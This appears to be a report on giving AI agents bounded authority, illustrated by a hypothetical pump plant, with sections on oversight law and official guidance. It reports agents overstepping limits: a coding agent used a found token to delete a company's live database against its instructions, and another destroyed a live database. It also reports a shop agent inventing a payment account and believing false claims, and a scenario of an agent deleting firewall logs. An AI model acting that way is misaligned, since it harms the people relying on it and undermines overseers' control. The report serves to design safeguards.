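A system with a low error rate can still make a few errors that cost far more than the rest. Suppose one order in 5,000 contains a mistake that stops production and costs $200,000. The average loss is $40 per order, twice the $20 cost of a review. But a test of 210 orders has a 96% chance of including no such mistake. To show that these mistakes are rarer than one in 5,000, the plant would need about 15,000 orders without one.

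Most companies can't wait that long, so they have to limit the possible loss instead. If the agent can't order critical parts or spend more than $1,000, the plant needs less evidence about mistakes with those parts. Google's narrower operating range worked on the same principle. Tests with deliberately difficult cases also help, because they can include situations that might otherwise take years to occur.

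#### Changed conditions

An agent's track record reflects past conditions, which may have changed. In the buildings studied by Luo and colleagues, mineral scale and dirt made chillers less efficient over months or years, until a cleaning suddenly restored them. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that carried out the AI's instructions.

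The pump plant's equivalents are a new supplier, a new product line or a change in how the warehouse records stock. The plant could base its count only on the last three months, and restart it for any type of decision that a major change affects. The record for other types of decision would remain valid, since a new bearing supplier, for example, doesn't make the agent worse at resequencing jobs.

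#### A new model version

A new model can make different mistakes even if it performs better on average. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating each changed version as a new candidate, unless the company has separately justified a procedure for learning during use. The same caution should apply to a planning agent's new instructions and tools, since they can change its decisions as much as a new model does.

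Applied strictly, this rule would have stopped the trials by Luo and colleagues, who retrained their model every day. Each version made one decision every five minutes, so it made at most 288 before being replaced. The researchers relied instead on tests before deployment, fixed limits on the settings and a fallback controller. That approach suits a system that changes gradually and whose limits prevent most harm, but it is less suitable when a plant switches to another vendor's language model.

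The pump plant doesn't have to repeat all its testing for each new version. It can replay the 400 orders from shadow mode overnight, including the eight that the old version got wrong, and have the buyer check only those where the new version chooses differently. If there are few of these, a week in shadow mode and a short trial with lower spending limits may be enough. Evidence about the guardrail still applies, because a check that blocked the old model's orders above $1,000 will also block the new model's.

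### What should narrow the limits again?

Before granting an agent authority, a company should decide which events will end that authority. Some events justify switching the agent off at once. In the trials with Trane, control returned automatically to the old rules if the AI violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests other triggers for returning to an earlier version, such as a spike in violations or an abnormal mix of tool calls. If the pump plant's agent normally places 300 orders a day and has placed 250 by 9:00, something is probably wrong even if every order is within the agent's limits.

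Other signs appear gradually and need a statistical rule. The plant audits 125 of the agent's decisions a week and normally expects one or two errors. It could narrow the agent's limits if a week's audit finds five or more. At the usual error rate of 1.3%, this would cause a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. If the error rate rose to 5%, each weekly audit would have about a three in four chance of detecting the rise. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner, but it would also narrow the limits more often when the error rate had not risen.

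The response to errors should be limited to the kinds of action they affect. If the errors are all in purchasing, the agent can keep resequencing jobs but go back to only proposing purchases. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends a return to shadow mode when unsupported actions increase or the available data change, until replay and a new small-scale trial again support letting the agent act. It also suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how often they have to undo its actions.

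If 300 daily purchases became proposals, the plant would need another way to handle most of them, because its planners have time for only 40 more reviews a day. The planners would review the urgent or expensive purchases, and the old reorder rule would have to handle the rest.

#### Who can do it

Narrowing the limits should be easier than widening them. Wrongly switching off a good agent costs the plant a few hours of savings, while leaving a faulty one running can cost much more. Any planner or shift supervisor should therefore be able to stop the agent or reduce its limits without asking for permission, and so should software. Widening the limits should require a named manager responsible for the results to review the evidence and sign the change. The agent should be able to escalate more often than its limits require, but never less often.

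The trials with Trane followed this pattern. Either the researchers or Trane could turn off the AI if they were uncomfortable with its choices. Only Trane could turn it back on, using a switch in the building's control system, so a fault in the AI could not put it back in control.

People also need to practise switching back to the old rules. Because the two controllers alternated daily, each building made that switch dozens of times in three months, which gave staff good reason to trust that the fallback worked. The pump plant could run one day a month without its agent to test the old reorder rule, keep the planners in practice, and provide a new comparison of results with and without the agent.

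## How does delegation within limits fail?

An agent with limits can do damage in four ways. It can take a permitted action that is wrong, or many permitted actions that together cause harm. It can also act under limits that rely on false data, or act outside the scope that people meant to give it. Each failure needs a different control, so a company has to identify the failure before it changes anything.

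The late bearings at the pump plant could lead to all four, even though the agent may spend no more than $1,000 extra. (The plant's figures are invented, as before.)

| Failure | What happens at the plant | Why the $1,000 limit doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted action is wrong | The agent spends $900 extra on bearings, although running other jobs first would have cost nothing | $900 is below the limit |
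| Permitted actions add up | The agent places the same $900 order 50 times | Each order is below the limit |
| The data are false | A wrong price on record makes an extra cost of $1,800 look like $200 | The software compares the limit with the wrong number |
| The agent leaves its scope | The agent finds a planner's password and orders through the planner's account | The limit applies only to the agent's own account |

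### A permitted action can still be wrong

Limits rule out some actions and leave the model to choose among the rest. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested how well a model makes such choices by letting one run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler.

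The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others asked for them too. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and it lost the most by buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since 99% of the customers were staff. The agent said it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

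None of this exceeded the agent's authority, because Anthropic had put it in charge of stock and prices.

#### What extra procedures changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before it ordered. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to go to a person before every purchase.

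According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple instruction to the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

The second addition, a manager for the shopkeeper, worked less well. The manager was another AI agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a good reason not to let one copy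 of a model approve another copy's spending.

The better results can't be attributed to the procedures alone, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its employees grew tired of haggling. The agents also continued to make some bad decisions. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

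A rule in the checkout system that rejects any price below cost would have prevented the losses on metal cubes, however persuasive the customers were. The rule is easy to write, but it would also block sensible clearance sales, so a person would have to approve those. The pump plant could set its purchasing system to block premium prices for parts until the scheduling software has checked whether reordering jobs would solve the problem. The check would add a few seconds to each order and save the $900.

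Rules like these cover only mistakes that somebody has foreseen, and nobody at Anthropic had foreseen the mistake with the onions. Escalating to a planner is safer when the agent has never made that type of contract before, though it takes a few minutes of the planner's time. Random audits can find bad choices among familiar types of contract, but only after the agent has spent the money.

### Harmless actions can add up

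One of the best-documented cases of permitted actions adding up to a large loss did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

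Knight's order router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could take part in a new trading programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. It used the same software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missing code.

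On the morning of 1 August, the switch started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each customer order and stop when the order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested Power Peg without it. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. It generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per customer order.

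The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would not have stopped the trades. Together, they left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

#### The missing limits

The router had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

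Knight also had no firm-wide exposure cap that could stop orders automatically. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed that limit in about one second.

Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources.

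One limit did exist, a cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

#### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the switch to start Power Peg on those servers too.

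Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

The router had the same kind of authority as an AI agent. It could commit the company's money many times a second without anyone's approval, so an ordinary software fault was enough to cause a disaster. An AI agent can go wrong in more ways, for example by misreading an error message and trying again. Plant staff could also easily repeat the engineers' mistake, because undoing the latest change seems the natural response to trouble. They should halt the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

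According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It would have taken a second technician very little time. An automatic halt is more expensive, because it sometimes stops legitimate business. But even if false alarms had cost Knight $1 million each and happened ten times a year, the loss that morning would have equaled the cost of 46 years of them. At the pump plant, a daily cap of $10,000 would stop the repeated $900 order after the eleventh.

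### The data behind a limit can be false

Software checks a limit by comparing a proposed action with a record. Suppose the bearings normally cost $20 a set and the second supplier charges $24.50. For 400 sets, the extra cost is $1,800, and the agent has to escalate. But if someone has entered the normal price as $24, the software calculates an extra cost of $200 and lets the order through. The agent and the guardrail have both worked as designed, and the log contains nothing suspicious.

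In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because of test data. It had used the data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using it to generate automated price quotes. Knight responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. Knight hadn't asked whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it had no way of testing whether they were relying on stale data.

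An agent can also produce the false data itself. In the first phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In the second phase, it accepted false claims from other people. During a vote on the AI manager's name, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. The agent believed this without evidence and, after further confusion, announced that a member of staff was the shop's new chief executive.

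The pump plant would have a similar weakness if the agent could record an approval because of an email. Anyone who wrote a convincing email claiming that the production manager had approved the $1,800 could then raise the agent's spending limit. The purchasing system should accept approvals only from the manager's own login, which takes the manager a minute.

For prices and stock counts, the best control is to compare them with an independent source. The purchasing system could compare the normal price on record with the last five invoices and hold the order if they differ by more than 5%. The false price of $24 would fail this test because it is 20% too high, but genuine price changes of more than 5% would fail too. If the check held six of the plant's 300 daily purchases, it would take 24 minutes of the planners' time a day. A rule about the age of the data takes less work, but it misses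 recent records that are wrong. If somebody fills both sources from the same spreadsheet, comparing them won't catch errors in that spreadsheet.

### An agent can act outside its authorised scope

A company may authorise an agent to do one thing while the agent's passwords and permissions let it do much more. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars.

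The agent had been working on a routine task when it ran into a problem with login credentials. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab relays an account from Railway, which hosted the database. By that account, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer and used it to tell Railway's system to delete the storage volume that held the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

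| Limit | State at the time |
|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive commands | Present, but the agent did not follow them |
| Permissions of the access token | Badly set: the token covered the whole account |
| Delay before a deletion takes effect | Missing for commands from software, though people using Railway's website had 48 hours to undo one |
| Confirmation before deletion | Missing for commands from software |

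Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation, in which it cited a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands and said it had guessed instead of checking. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so a literal reader could conclude that the rule didn't cover databases. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible confession without a reliable record of its reasons. The token and the missing delay are better established, since Railway acknowledges both.

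Early reports described a lasting loss. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newer backups were on the same volume as the database, and that Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It has since extended its website's 48-hour delay to software commands.

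A token limited to a single project or a test environment would have stopped the deletion, if the live database was outside it. Railway already offered narrower tokens, so this control would have taken a few minutes and some extra work to manage several tokens. The 48-hour delay requires two more days of storage and inconveniences customers whose scripts need to delete data immediately. It also doesn't prevent an interruption, because even if the deletion can be undone, a car rental firm with a customer at the counter can't see the booking until someone notices the deletion.

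A similar case followed in July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, so there was no limit to stop it. Giving the agent a login that worked only on test systems would have prevented the loss, but the developer would have had to maintain two sets of logins and make changes to the live database personally.

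#### How often agents break rules

Simulations, unlike incidents, can show how often agents attempt forbidden actions. In the 2026 airline and retail tests of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, described earlier, agents did so in about one trial in ten. That figure counts only breaches of rules that the researchers had turned into code.

Failure rates vary widely between models. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models place orders in a simulated supply chain. Some, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models generally performed much better, but the PocketOS deletion shows that a recent model can still go beyond its task.

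At the pump plant, the agent could use a planner's password left in a shared folder to get around every limit on its own account. Before the agent starts work, someone should search its computer for logins it doesn't need. The search takes an afternoon and has to be repeated whenever the system changes.

### Two agents can destabilise each other

Permitted actions by different agents can also add up. Suppose the pump plant's scheduling agent starts each job four hours after its parts arrive, to leave time for inspection, while its purchasing agent keeps stock low by asking suppliers to deliver just as a job is due to start. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they can delay a job by another four hours every time the agents update their plans.

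The bearings are due at 8:00 and the pump job at 12:00. The purchasing agent moves the delivery to 12:00, so the scheduling agent moves the job to 16:00. The next day, the purchasing agent moves the delivery to 16:00, and the job keeps slipping by four hours a day. The scheduling agent may delay a job by four hours from the schedule published each morning, so it never breaks its limit. After six days, the job is 24 hours late and has used up the one-day margin before shipping, but neither agent's log contains an error.

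#### Experiments with the Beer Game

Researchers study this kind of instability with the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory form a supply chain, and every week each decides how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and goods typically take two weeks to arrive. When human players run short, they tend to panic and order too much, and the swings in orders grow along the chain towards the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

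Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent and ran the same 25-week game 30 times. In one experiment, customers bought exactly four units every week. Even so, the agents' orders differed from run to run. The differences were small at the retailer, larger towards the factory, and grew over the weeks. The researchers measure this growth with the ratio

Ψₖ = Var(qₖ) / Var(qₖ₋₁)

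where Var(qₖ) is how much the order of company k varies between runs in a given week, and k − 1 is the company that orders from it. If the ratio is 2 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the variance at the factory is eight times the variance at the retailer.

The instability remained even when each order was the majority choice of 10 or 100 of the model's answers. Long and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors, such as ignoring goods already on the way, which a majority vote repeats.

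Two other measures did help. The table gives total costs for agents based on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. The last column shows the standard deviation of the costs divided by their average.

| Setup | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Cap on each agent's spending | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Training on results from the whole chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

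The cap needed no training, and it improved the worst run much more than the average one. It limited spending to twice total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance but a company would have to forecast. Long and colleagues warn that too tight a cap can stop agents from responding to a real surge in demand.

Training worked only when the agents learned from the costs of all four companies. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain performed worse than it did without training. If the pump plant rewards its purchasing agent for low stock and its scheduling agent for punctuality, it should therefore also measure the combined cost of their decisions.

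Student teams playing under the same conditions did worse than the Qwen agents, whose costs were 77% lower even without any controls. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that teams of AI agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but that their orders varied much less than those of human players.

More autonomy for one agent may also shift costs to another. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, scored how independently agents acted in a simulated Beer Game and compared the scores with costs. The overall link was weak, but higher autonomy went with better results for companies near the factory and worse results for those near the customer. All of these experiments simulate a simple chain with one decision a week, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it would cause problems in a real plant.

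#### Breaking the loop

The plant could detect the pump job's repeated delays by measuring them from the date it first set for the job, instead of from that morning's schedule. The second four-hour delay would then exceed the limit and go to a planner. Planners would have more changes to review, since some jobs have good reasons to move twice. The plant could also bar both agents from changing anything due within the next two days, but they would then respond more slowly to a real breakdown.

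The cheapest remedy is probably to bar the purchasing agent from postponing a delivery because a job has moved. The bearings would sometimes arrive early and sit in the warehouse. If storage and capital cost 10% of the goods' value a year, keeping $8,000 worth of bearings for an extra week costs about $15.

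## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

The manager who owns a process should set the agent's limits, engineers should enforce them, and reviewers should decide the cases the agent escalates. The company is responsible to everyone outside it for the result. Few laws regulate machine schedules or parts orders, but EU law regulates software that makes decisions about people, and US law requires stockbrokers to set limits before orders reach the market.

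### Who decides what

At the pump plant, whose figures are again invented, the work could be divided like this.

| Role | Decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process owner | What the agent may do, and up to what size | The purchasing manager sets the $1,000 limit |
| Engineers | How the software enforces the limits | They put the rule in the purchasing system and test it with an $1,800 order |
| Reviewers | Escalated cases | A planner approves or rejects the $1,800 order |
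| Senior management | Conflicts between process owners, and how much risk to accept | The plant director decides how much lateness a moved job is worth |

The purchasing manager knows what a wrong order costs and has to explain any overspending, so she is the right person to set the limit. The engineers know whether the software applies the limit to every order. If these jobs are separate, an engineer dealing with a blocked order at night can't raise the limit to get it through.

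IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, divides responsibilities in a similar way. Leaders, such as department heads, define what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build and monitor the agents, and security teams define basic guardrails. IMDA also recommends that nobody give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a planner who may spend $2,000 shouldn't authorise an agent to spend $5,000.

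Reviewers need enough time to check each case. If two planners receive 230 escalations in a day and one of them misses a wrong order, the manager who let so many cases reach them shares the blame.

None of this changes the company's responsibility to outsiders. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did, so a supplier can normally hold the plant to an order placed by the plant's AI agent. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

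### What a record has to contain

A good record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct a decision months later. For the late bearings, it could contain the following.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | The agent's own account, working for the purchasing department |
| What started the action | The supplier's email about the delay |
| The data at that moment | Normal price $20 a set, second supplier's price $24.50 |
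| The versions in use | The model, its instructions and the limits |
| The limit that applied | $1,000 extra per order, set by the purchasing manager |
| What the reviewer saw and did | Three options and the reason for escalation, then approval at 6:40 |
| What happened next | The order number and the supplier's confirmation |

Companies often forget to record what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove the override but not what was on the screen, the system's confidence level, or which version of the model produced the advice.

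The plant should store copies of the data instead of links to live records, because a link to the stock record will show the current stock, not the stock at the time of the decision. If each of the 2,000 daily decisions takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of 250 working days needs about 10 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to delete them.

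In another of the directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The log looks normal because every action comes from the agent's trusted account. The plant should therefore record what started each action as well as which account carried it out.

The plant also needs to set how long it keeps records. In most US states, a buyer or seller has four years to sue over a sale of goods, so the plant should keep purchasing records at least that long. It can delete records of a job's place in the queue much sooner.

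### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
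- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the way people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A bounded agent could therefore comply if people can stop it and reverse its output. The requirement that a system stop in a safe state matters for agents that work in several steps, because a sudden stop can leave a task half finished. Only remote biometric identification systems need separate confirmation by two people, and that rule has exceptions.

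The company that uses a high-risk system has duties too. Article 26, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Before an employer starts using the system, it must tell affected workers and their representatives.

#### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signing of the amending law to 8 July and its entry into force to 27 July. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

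| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Accounts of the amendment differ on machinery. The National Law Review lists machinery among the products affected by the postponement. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional agreement in May exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the separate Machinery Regulation. A plant that wants to use AI as a safety component in a machine should have a lawyer check the final text. A planning agent that only changes the order of jobs isn't a safety component.

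### Scheduling machines and scheduling people

Suppose a milling machine fails and the pump plant's agent postpones three jobs. This decision is about machines and materials, so it is usually outside the high-risk list. If the agent also assigns overtime to the operators with the best attendance, it is allocating work based on people's behaviour, which can be a high-risk use under point 4(b) of Annex III.

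The Act includes such systems because they can affect workers' career prospects, livelihoods and rights (Recital 57). The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a retail or logistics company whose software assigns shifts according to punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings. The best-rated workers get the most important shifts, and the others may get fewer shifts and less pay. The Commission classes this system as high-risk. It places a courier company's parcel-tracking system outside the list because that system alerts an employee to labelling and routing mistakes without evaluating anyone.

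| What the agent does at the plant | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Moves three jobs after a breakdown | Outside the list |
| Gives overtime to the operators with the best attendance | High-risk |
| Assigns any available operator who is certified for the machine | Probably outside, but less clear |
| Collects attendance records into a monthly report, without scores or warnings | On the list but exempt |

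The third case is difficult because software can be high-risk even if it doesn't base assignments on workers' behaviour. In another of the Commission's examples, a public administration uses AI to assign teachers and doctors to posts by test scores, seniority and location. That system is high-risk because it determines people's working conditions and careers. Choosing who runs a lathe for a day has a much smaller effect, unless the same few operators always get the worst-paid work.

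Having the agent propose decisions instead of making them doesn't necessarily take it off the AI Act's high-risk list. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that software which meaningfully shapes access to jobs is covered even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm also notes that a listed system can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks if it profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability. The Act therefore mainly distinguishes between types of decision, whereas a plant's own limits mostly depend on the size of an action and how easily people can undo it.

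A permitted use can also change gradually. The agent's log records when each job started and finished, and the shift plan lists who was working. If managers have the AI combine the two to rank operators by speed, a tool for scheduling machines becomes one for evaluating workers. The simplest protection is to keep operators' names out of the data the agent can read.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their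 own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

Moving an operator's lunch break by half an hour is a decision about a person, unlike moving a batch of pump housings, but its effect is probably too small to count. Cutting the operator's overtime for a month because of an attendance score could have a large enough effect. Consent is a weak legal basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse.

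European data protection authorities expect the person involved in a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, so a supervisor's click alone does not stop the decision from being "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. A copilot that ranks operators for overtime might be treated the same way if supervisors almost always follow its ranking. The Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the current text before relying on these details.

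### A law that requires preset limits

The closest legal model for a bounded agent is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains several controls that a plant could copy.

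| What the broker's controls must do | A similar control at the pump plant |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds in total | A daily cap of $10,000 on extra purchases |
| Reject orders outside set price or size limits, one by one or over a short period | A limit of $1,000 per order and a cap on orders per hour |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | A block on a second identical order for the same bearings |
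| Restrict access to approved people and accounts | A separate account for the agent |
| Send reports to surveillance staff immediately after each trade | A live list of completed purchases |

The first two controls apply before an order reaches the market, so the broker must block a bad order and can't just report it later. The rule applies equally to orders from people and from software. The broker chooses the threshold amounts, which must be "appropriate", and must be able to defend them. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under this rule.

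The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, by written contract and after a thorough investigation, but it remains responsible for those checks. It may not hand over the financial limits. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff have said that brokers may use risk-management tools from independent companies. The equivalent for the plant would be to buy a guardrail from a vendor but let only its own managers change the $1,000 limit.

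At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work and keep a record of the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls meet the rule. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, notes in *Market Access Rule* that firms base this certificate on periodic tests. A plant manager who has to sign a similar statement every year will probably ask whether anyone has tested the controls by trying to place an $1,800 order.

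The model has limits outside finance. Software can calculate the value of a share order before sending it, but it can't express the full cost of a poor job sequence as one number in advance. The case for making such controls compulsory is also weaker in a plant, because a pump maker that buys 20,000 unnecessary bearings mostly harms itself, while a runaway trading program can disrupt prices for everyone in the market.

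### What official guidance recommends

Governments have also published advice on AI agents and industrial systems. It isn't binding by itself, but it gives companies a reasonable standard to compare their practice with.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, appeared in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework in January. IMDA has since revised the framework with feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian-led guidance on agents followed in May.

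#### Approval

CISA and its partners recommend that companies limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes a controller's logic, a safety threshold or readings from a second sensor can trigger a check by a person.

IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent when many are running. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the May guidance also calls for human approval of actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets and deleting critical records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, also requires a way for people to intervene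 in irreversible or high-risk actions.

In a case study in IMDA's framework, for example, the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, with audits of a sample every two weeks |
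| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. It also puts granting access in its first group, which is questionable because someone may read the documents before an engineer revokes access that the agent wrongly granted.

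#### Limits

The May guidance sets the strictest limits. It advises companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises companies to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. For example, if the pump plant reorders the same $40 gaskets every day, it could keep more of them in stock.

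Read strictly, this advice would let the plant's agent make small purchases and reversible schedule changes, but not run the whole purchasing process. Later advice, issued in July by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), allows for widening an agent's autonomy and permissions but recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. In August, after an incident, the directorate repeated that individuals should avoid giving agents broad access and should have a person review and approve their actions.

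IMDA concentrates on how companies enforce limits. It prefers using access controls to block a tool over giving an agent written instructions not to use it, and recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. The May guidance adds that software should check permissions at each action. An agent that checks them only when it starts could keep buying from a supplier hours after the plant blocked that supplier.

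#### Fallback

CISA and its partners give the most specific guidance on fallback. They recommend that companies set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops below an acceptable level. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Staff need to keep the skills to run the process without AI, and emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

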